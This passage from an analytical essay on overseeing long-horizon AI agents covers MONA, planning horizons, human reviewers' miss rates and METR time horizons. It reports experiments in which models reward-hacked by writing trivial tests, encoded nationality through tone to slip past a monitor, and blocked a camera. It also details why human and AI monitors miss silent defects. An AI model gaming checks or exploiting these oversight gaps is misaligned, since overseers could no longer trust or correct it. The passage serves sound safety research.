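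The puzzle suits voting unusually well because every move has one right answer, a short description contains everything needed to find it, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution and leave inventing plans to future work. In a preliminary experiment, models also voted on how to break a multiplication problem into parts, and the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Arithmetic problems also have a single right answer, unlike many decisions an overseer faces, such as whether a change to a company's database is worth the risk.

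The results are weak evidence of how well panels of people would do. A model can answer the same question again without remembering its first answer, so another sample removes errors that came from chance. A person's error may come from something they don't know, and a colleague with the same training may not know it either. People are also slow. At five seconds a vote, 3 million votes would take more than 4,000 hours.

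Researchers could, however, test human reviewers in the same way, by giving pairs of them cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each reviewer errs 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 10 of 1,000 cases. A shared blind spot covering 1% of cases would raise that to about 18. This test could expose a large blind spot with fairly few cases, but ruling out one that covers 5 cases per million would be as hard as confirming so low an error rate in a single overseer.

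## Can the agent be made to plan less far ahead instead?

Voting and debate are meant to make oversight reliable enough for a long horizon. Designers could instead accept the reliability people already have and shorten the agent's horizon to match. This can improve the agent's results when its information is poor, and it weakens the agent's incentive to influence people. But the overseer must then consider the distant effects that the agent ignores.

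A shorter planning horizon does not make damage less lasting. Suppose an action gives 20 units of reward immediately but ends all later reward, which would otherwise be 1 unit per step. An agent with a horizon of 10 steps takes the action because it values the whole future at only 10 units. People with a horizon of 100 steps lose 80 units from that choice. Planning less far ahead can protect an agent from errors in its long-range predictions, but it can also lead the agent into traps it would otherwise have avoided.

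### How far to plan with poor information

Planning far ahead takes a lot of computing power, so programmers often give an agent a shorter horizon than the task calls for and accept slightly worse plans. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a shorter horizon can produce better plans if the agent has estimated its model of the world from data. An agent that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from, so it is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. Their bound on the loss has one term for the reward ignored by a shorter horizon, which shrinks as the horizon lengthens, and one for errors in the model, which grows. If the model is exact, only the loss from ignoring later reward remains. A companion paper, *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow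 Planning*, identifies features of the rewards and environment that keep this loss small.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when the agent has to infer its goal from a person's demonstrations. Let H₀ be the planning horizon of the person, H the horizon the learner assumes, and N the number of demonstrated choices. Their bound uses discount factors, but it is simpler in terms of horizons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost is at most

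2H² × √(ln(S × P / 2δ) / 2N) + (H₀ − H),

where S is the number of states, P is the number of policies the learner might choose, and the unit is the largest possible reward for one step. The part with the square root is the loss from poor information, and H₀ − H is the loss from the short view.

Suppose the person plans 100 steps ahead in a world with 100 states and four actions in each, and δ is 5%. The table shows how the best horizon changes as the learner sees more demonstrations.

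| Demonstrated choices | Limit on the loss if the learner also plans 100 steps ahead | Best horizon | Limit on the loss at the best horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 539 | 9 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 171 | 29 | 85 |
| 10,000,000 | 54 | 93 | 54 |
| 100,000,000 | 17 | 100 | 17 |

The best horizon grows as the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as much data doubles it, until it reaches the person's own horizon. The bounds are very loose, though. At most 100 units are at stake, so even with 100,000 demonstrations the bounds guarantee almost nothing at any horizon.

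Xu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the number of policies, which they say rises with the horizon from one at γ = 0. That holds if the reward is fixed, but here the learner chooses the reward. The learner can make any policy optimal at any horizon by rewarding whatever that policy does in each state, so the table uses the same number of policies throughout. The trade-off remains because the loss from poor information also contains H².

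In experiments on four kinds of grid world, the person's γ was 0.99, and the researchers counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the person's. The best γ for the learner was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data. It was high with very few demonstrations, because looking ahead helped the learner guess the right action in states it had not seen. With more demonstrations, it fell sharply and then gradually rose again. A designer doesn't need to know the best γ in advance, because holding back a fifth of the demonstrations and choosing the γ that best predicted them worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the right answers.

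We can learn little from these results about unreliable overseers, whose biases more data would not remove. The demonstrations were flawless, and the information was poor only because there was too little of it. The agent could also reach every state in the grid worlds from every other, so there were no traps. The score counted a ruinous action the same as a trivial one.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted overseers

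Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a way to shorten the agent's horizon without giving up on long-term goals. At each step, training rewards the agent for the immediate result plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with everything that follows. The agent learns to maximise this sum for the current step only, as if γ were 0. Any foresight it learns from this training must come from the approval scores.

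MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want if they understood it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step that sets up a later cheat gets credit for the reward the cheat brings. Under MONA, the early step gets credit only if the overseer thinks it is a good step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

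The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

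In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. After ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit because it had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected its decisions.

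The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents with short horizons did what the designers wanted, while those with longer ones learned to block the camera. When more boxes were needed to block the camera, the agent could safely have a longer horizon. A designer who knew how many steps the shortest cheat took could set the horizon just below that, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that real designers will not know this number and will have to guess conservatively.

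### Scoring steps or scoring outcomes

Scoring every step takes an overseer far more effort than scoring only the finished work, but it can produce better results. Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of a model's mathematical reasoning, and used their judgments to train a program that rates solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% compared with using only the final answers.

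It is less clear that long tasks require such detailed feedback. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied a learner that has a set of recorded runs and only a total score for each. They prove that it can estimate the reward of the individual steps well enough to predict the value of a policy to within about

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(R/δ) / n),

ignoring constants. Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, R is the number of candidate reward functions, and the total score is at most 1. C measures coverage. It is 10 if the policy takes some action in some state ten times as often as the recorded runs did, and no other action is further out of line. For the same accuracy on tasks ten times as long, the learner may need 1,000 times as many runs. That is a lot, but researchers had feared that the number would grow exponentially.

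They feared this because a given sequence of actions may almost never appear in the data. If the recorded runs chose between two actions at random for 100 steps, any given sequence would appear about once in 10^30 runs, though each action would appear in half the runs at every step. Jia and colleagues show that the data only needs to cover the individual actions. A learner might overrate the early steps of a run and underrate the later ones by the same amount, so that the total came out right. But if runs with different beginnings pass through the same state and then continue differently, the errors no longer cancel, so they show up in the totals.

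This argument applies only if different runs reach the same state. A language model's state usually includes everything it has written so far, so two runs that have diverged never reach the same state again. The coverage number C can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for an agent that explores instead of learning from recorded runs, and the number of runs again grows as H³. But the paper also gives a two-step task in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function if the agent receives only outcomes, but not if it receives a reward for each step. The number of extra runs that outcome-only feedback requires therefore depends on more than the length of the task.

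Turning far-sighted judgments into step scores also requires care if the agent adds up the scores. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and 0.6 at the next step. If each step's score is the total reward still to come, the 0.6 counts twice, so the worse action gets 1.2 and the better one gets 1. Jia and colleagues prove that training on this kind of score can produce the wrong policy. The problem is avoided if the score is instead how much better the action is than what some fixed policy would do on average, whichever policy that is. A MONA agent never adds up scores from different steps, so both kinds of score favour the same actions for it.

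These theorems assume that the scores are right. If the agent can corrupt the final score, as it did with its own tests and with the camera, feedback on outcomes teaches it to do so. Scoring each step does not by itself prevent this. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the models with ordinary training also received step scores but still learned to cheat, because training also gave early steps credit for later rewards.

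### Can short-sighted agents compete?

An agent trained with MONA almost always earns less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward over the whole task. The second agent gets some of its extra reward by cheating and some through good strategies that people fail to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it. Missing such moves would be a pure loss in a game with exact rules, but when the reward may be wrong, people can't easily tell a brilliant move from a successful cheat.

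An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer could. If the approval scores accurately measure how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. If they accurately measure how well the best possible policy would do, the agent is optimal. Plaut and colleagues, in contrast, guarantee only that their agent comes close to its mentor's performance.

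Still, a developer who uses MONA gives up measured performance for a benefit that may be hard to see, and competitors may not do the same. Farquhar and colleagues meant it for much more capable systems than those of early 2025, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, whose cheating they thought developers could probably detect and correct.

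### Can an agent trained on short steps have distant aims?

An agent trained to optimize one step at a time may still care about later steps. Language models learn to predict the next word, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent could likewise learn to pursue long-term goals of its own under short-sighted training. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. MONA removes the reward for long-term scheming, but a model might have acquired long-term goals from other training.

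There is some evidence that MONA can also remove existing bad habits. An agent that always blocked the camera learned to stop when trained with MONA, in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. But this agent cheated openly during training. An agent that behaved well during training in order to pursue its aims later would earn full approval, so MONA would give it no reason to change.

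A shorter horizon is not guaranteed to make an agent less effective at getting reward, including by cheating. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 units, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A short-sighted agent could also stumble on the first part of a long cheat if that part earned immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for cheats.

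The definition of a step also matters, because MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Each step must therefore be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it and the overseer can judge it. For very capable agents, this could mean very short steps and a great many judgments.

### How reliable must the approval be?

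The overseer's scores have to become more precise as the future they cover gets longer. Suppose a good step earns 1 unit of reward and each score is wrong by at most *e* units. The agent may then choose an action up to 2*e* worse than the best one at each step, so over H steps it can lose up to 2*e*H. To keep the loss below 10% of the available reward, *e* must be below 0.05. But each score estimates all future reward, which is about H units, so the overseer has to be accurate to within 0.05% of the total at a horizon of 100 steps, and to within 0.0005% at 10,000.

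H here is how far ahead people care about the results, so setting the agent's own γ to 0 does not reduce it. The calculation assumes the worst case. Real errors would not always point the agent in the wrong direction, and an error that raised all the scores equally would do no harm. Whether a longer horizon requires a better overseer still depends, as in Kosoy's t^(2/3) theorem, on whether people's errors stay the same size in units of reward or grow with the total reward.

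Traps should be easier to score than everyday choices, because the difference in value is so large. An overseer who recognises a trap can give it a score far below that of every other action. The agent has no foresight of its own, so if the overseer does not recognise the trap, the agent will enter it whenever that step has the highest approval score.

The cheating can return if the overseer sees what an action leads to, though this is the obvious way to improve the scores. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that an unchanging copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through its tone again, because the copy responded to the tone. The researchers recommend that overseers instead predict how useful an action will be, without seeing the outcome. Overseers may consult a prediction market or a research team, but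 better predictors could create the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the reward was undeserved.

Imprecise scores also give designers a reason to lengthen the agent's horizon. In the camera task, the researchers added random errors to the approval scores and found that agents then needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even when the errors were large, an agent with the right horizon performed well without blocking the camera, but finding that horizon required knowing what cheating looked like.

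Replacing ideal approval with a learned substitute has so far worked badly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the original experiment's published data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath then trained a simple program to provide the approval scores. With the best version, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Most of these results come from single training runs of at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath notes that the learned overseer may not be the reason the agent never cheated, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

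## How many errors do people miss when they review an agent's work?

Delegation, voting and step-by-step approval all depend on someone noticing when the work is wrong. In the most direct experiment so far, programmers reviewing a coding agent's work left about three in five hidden defects in place and were usually confident that the work was right. Nobody seems to have measured how that rate changes as an agent's runs get longer, so the evidence on longer horizons is indirect. It comes from short tasks, AI monitors and older research on people who watch machines.

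### Six short programming tasks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each build six small Python functions with the help of a coding agent. For two of the functions, the agent wrote correct code. For another two, its code failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. The last two contained a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. Participants could submit a function only after it passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

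One function was supposed to total a gym member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the full charge as the balance instead of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have exposed the error.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they resolved the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate was 75% for the refund defect and 8%, or one person in 12, for a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who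 rarely did.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the 43 failures came from not checking at all. But in 29 of the failures they never tested anything specific to the task's requirements, and often just reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five more they tested for a different problem. In another five they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. An approver only has to block bad work, so counting those last four as caught lowers the miss rate from 61% to about 55%.

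Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer average includes time spent repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped. Participants also did far worse on the timetable task than on the refund task, even though they spent longer on it (an average of 8.7 minutes, compared with 6.1).

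After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their work had performed. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked no more often than before, but they targeted their checks better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

Visible failures may also sharpen attention, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers would be less attentive for most of a long run, because most steps succeed.

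### What short tasks leave out

These tasks favoured the reviewer because each involved a single function with written requirements, and two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. However, nothing important depended on the result, and one participant said they would have checked more if it had. The experiment shows that people can miss most hidden defects even in small pieces of work, but it didn't measure how many they would miss on the thousandth decision of a run, or when only one decision in a thousand is faulty.

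The tasks were also separate, so a defect in one could not cause errors in the next. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on requests where it could. After a single uncaught mistake, the agent's failure rate on its next request rose by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. Part of the rise occurred because the requests that followed a mistake were harder. But when agents attempted the same requests starting from the human developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often. A missed defect in a long run can therefore lead to more defects, which the reviewer also has to find.

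### Other tests of reviewers

Reviewers miss errors at similar rates in other kinds of work. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge short AI-written statements of what a function's output must satisfy. The programmers accepted 51% of the incorrect statements and 74% of the correct ones, with equal confidence in both cases. The difference in acceptance rates shows that their judgments contained some information.

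In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing an agent that searches the web. In one task the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In a later experiment, 12 people had about five minutes to judge each finished answer. With the ordinary interface they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, or 46%. Participants in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

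Records from real use are harder to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three X-ray experiments run by teams of agents, in which the human on the team caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the lower-level agents' errors. Other agents caught some of the errors first, so these aren't detection rates in the same sense. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) is more encouraging. The user of one working agent system discovered about 70% of the silent failures that came to light over eight weeks. But nobody knows how many failures went undetected, and this user may have been unusually attentive.

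### Attention, rare faults and trust in machines

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, and three of their findings suggest that a reviewer's error rate would change over a long agent run.

In 1948 Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. It includes an analysis of 138 experimental conditions in which people's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, usually considered a medium to large effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause of this decline. People may become worse at seeing the signal, demand stronger evidence before they report it, or stop looking. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could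 restore detection, but urging people to pay attention did not.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but they were no worse at telling targets from everything else. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects.

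A reviewer therefore catches a smaller share of a more reliable agent's faults. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, making faults 50 times rarer makes missed faults only about 12 times rarer, from 35 per 1,000 items to 3. Most of the experiments used fault rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, so they provide little evidence about the much lower rates that a long run of irreversible decisions requires. Feedback, which helped Mackworth's observers, seems to make this problem worse, because people who are told after every item that there was nothing to find learn to expect nothing.

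Third, people defer to a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

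In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make these problems worse. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. The record of a run mixes plans, reasoning and tool results, and grows faster than anyone can follow. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. The same assumption let silent defects through in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

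Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill to check it. If so, an overseer becomes less reliable the longer they rely on the agent, whereas the advisor theorems either hold the overseer's reliability fixed or require it to rise with the horizon. The argument is plausible, but it draws mostly on studies of older automation and of AI assistants. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much or how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents' work.

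### Do people review longer work less well?

A direct test would give people agent runs of different lengths, or different amounts of time to check the same run. No published experiment appears to have done either. The material for such a test exists. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a collection of 2,620 agent runs in which annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run. The runs in the paper's long-horizon benchmark range from 20 to 200 steps.

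The closest evidence on how a record's length affects review comes from AI monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models pick out the decisions in an agent's work that a user ought to verify. Three models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of cases on the shortest third of records from real coding sessions, and in 42% on the longest third, which were several times as long. The long and short records came from different sessions, so the long ones may also have been harder in other ways. We can't assume the drop would be the same size for people, who might tire sooner than a model or be better at skipping what doesn't matter.

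*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to confirm independently. Longer work is usually harder to confirm, although a long run with one easily tested result could be an exception.

The best evidence on how time pressure affects review comes from patent examiners. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that when a promotion reduces the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Hackathon participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) said they preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces but stopped doing so when time ran short. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), one fix silently turned off the validation of a program's inputs. Programs with faults like this still worked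 when demonstrated, and only people who had set aside time to read the code found the faults.

A longer run is most likely to affect the reviewer by leaving less time for each decision. At 10.8 minutes per decision, the average for a resolved defect, reviewing 1,000 decisions would take 180 hours and reviewing 10,000 would take 1,800, about a working year. If the reviewer's hours don't grow with the number of decisions, each decision gets less attention. The patent evidence suggests that the miss rate then rises, so a longer run could increase both the number of decisions and the share of errors missed.

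### Tools that help reviewers

Designers have tried to make agents' work easier to check, but so far they have had more success saving reviewers time than helping them catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence. People took an average of 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer with it, compared with 271 with the ordinary interface. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, but people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. People were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in error detection, but it showed no sign of a large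 one.

Kaufman and colleagues found that written explanations of AI-written statements brought no overall improvement, and that inaccurate or incomplete explanations could lower people's accuracy while making them more confident.

Sun and colleagues report clearer gains, but for AI monitors. Their method sorts the record of an agent's work into activities and links each one to its source, so that a monitor can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. On the longest third of the coding sessions, it raised the share of cases with a correct piece of evidence from 42% to 53%. Another test involved locating deliberate changes to a program's behaviour that broke none of its existing tests. The average score on the largest projects rose from 0.43 to 0.54 out of 1. Sun and colleagues also added the method to a coding agent and tried it on five research problems. In one, the agent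 told the user that validation data had leaked into training, but without the method it had not disclosed this. No experiment has yet measured whether people who use these reports miss fewer errors.

A reviewer also needs an accurate idea of how often the agent is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up facts to check drafts. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review.

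Misses of rare faults have proved particularly hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, and only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy mixed in short bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback only on those trials, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among mammograms was no better than having two people read each one. Pooling reviewers can reduce misses, but its value depends on how they work together and whether they tend to miss the same errors.

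### Observed misses and the error budget

A miss rate of 61% applies only to defects the agent has introduced, so the rate of fatal errors per decision is the agent's rate of fatal defects multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. With a 5% error budget, this rate must stay below 51 per million for 1,000 irreversible decisions and below about 5 per million for 10,000.

The table shows how many fatal defects an agent could introduce without exceeding that budget.

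| Reviewers | Defects missed | Fatal defects allowed per million, 1,000 decisions | Fatal defects allowed per million, 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, easiest task | 25% | 205 | 21 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 46% | 112 | 11 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 51% | 101 | 10 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, all tasks | 61% | 85 | 8.5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hardest task | 92% | 56 | 5.6 |
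| No review | 100% | 51 | 5.1 |

If a reviewer misses 61% of defects, the agent's error rate can be only about 1.7 times what the budget would allow with no review, however many decisions the agent makes. Nearly all the reliability therefore has to come from the agent. If an agent introduces 85 fatal defects per million decisions, this reviewer just meets the budget over 1,000 decisions. To meet it over 10,000, the reviewer could miss only 6% of defects.

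Current agents may be far from such rates. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs on security tasks. That is 17%, or about 2,000 times the 85 per million in the table. However, each run covered a whole task, and most faults in these tasks would not be traps.

The comparison assumes that each irreversible decision gets its own review, that every missed defect is fatal, and that the reviewer stops every defect they notice. It also assumes that fatal defects occur independently. If they came in clusters, as *Built on Broken Assumptions* suggests, an agent with the same average rate of fatal defects would be more likely to complete a run without any.

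The miss rates may not transfer to real irreversible decisions. The defects in these experiments were common, and people would probably miss a larger share of rare ones. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted defects can make reviewers look better than they are. However, the participants had little to lose, and people say they check more carefully when the stakes are high. Kosoy's t^(2/3) theorem depends on how much more carefully they check, but none of these experiments varied the stakes.

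## Have deployed agents outgrown the checking people give them?

In laboratory tests, reviewers missed about half of the hidden faults in an agent's work, so how much bad work gets past them depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Agents still fail often on the longest tasks they can do, and in early 2026 people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. But nearly all the actions people left unchecked seem to have been reversible, so the evidence that agents have outgrown human checking is much stronger for recoverable errors than for irreversible ones.

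### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It measures reliability, not how far ahead the agent plans. METR estimates it by timing these people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, having agents attempt the same tasks several times, and fitting a curve of success rate against task length.

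In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, up from 5 hours 20 minutes for the previous version, Opus 4.5. The newer figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

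METR has since extended its tests to far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these November 2026 evaluations. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. No automatic test can show whether an evaluation is any good, so this is some of the work that is hardest to check, and agents are weaker at it.

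The growth rate is better established than the horizons. METR estimates that the 50% horizon, the longest task an agent can finish half the time, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, the horizon becomes about seven times longer each year. If review takes a fixed fraction of the time a person would need for the task, reviewing a task of that length also takes about seven times longer each year.

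### What if half the time is not good enough?

On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^s, where h is the 50% horizon and s describes how sharply success falls with length. The longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability p is therefore

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s).

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Together they imply that s is about 0.81. The table uses this value to extrapolate to 90% and 99%, for which METR published no figures. The last column assumes a reviewer who accepts all the good work and half of the failures.

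| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5, in human time | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (published) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 33% |
| 80% (published) | 25 minutes | 11% |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 9 minutes | 5% |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 0.5% |

The tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about 280 times shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time. An agent that can do a morning's work half the time might reach 99% only on tasks that take a person seconds.

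The 29 seconds shouldn't be taken literally, though. The same formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, if its 80% horizon was around 70 minutes, as METR's analysis implies. That would make it less reliable than GPT-5 on very short tasks, even though its 50% horizon is five times as long. More likely, a few failures on easy tasks distort the whole curve. When METR refitted the curve as though Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. On the refitted curve, the 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes.

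Cutting work into smaller pieces may also help less than the formula suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. A designer who splits half-hour tasks into five-minute ones would then have six times as many results to check, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

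Agents may not reach 99.9% reliability however short their tasks are. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% for tasks of any length, prompted by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. But most failed tasks do no permanent damage, so these failure rates can't be compared directly with an error budget for irreversible mistakes.

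Failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting over several attempts can therefore help only with the mixed tasks. A reviewer who knew which kinds of task the agent always fails could concentrate on those or avoid delegating them.

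Reviewers of real work probably have more to catch than METR's benchmark suggests. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert a general index of AI capability into horizons, so part of the gap may come from that conversion rather than from the difference between tests and real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

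### How people supervise agents in practice

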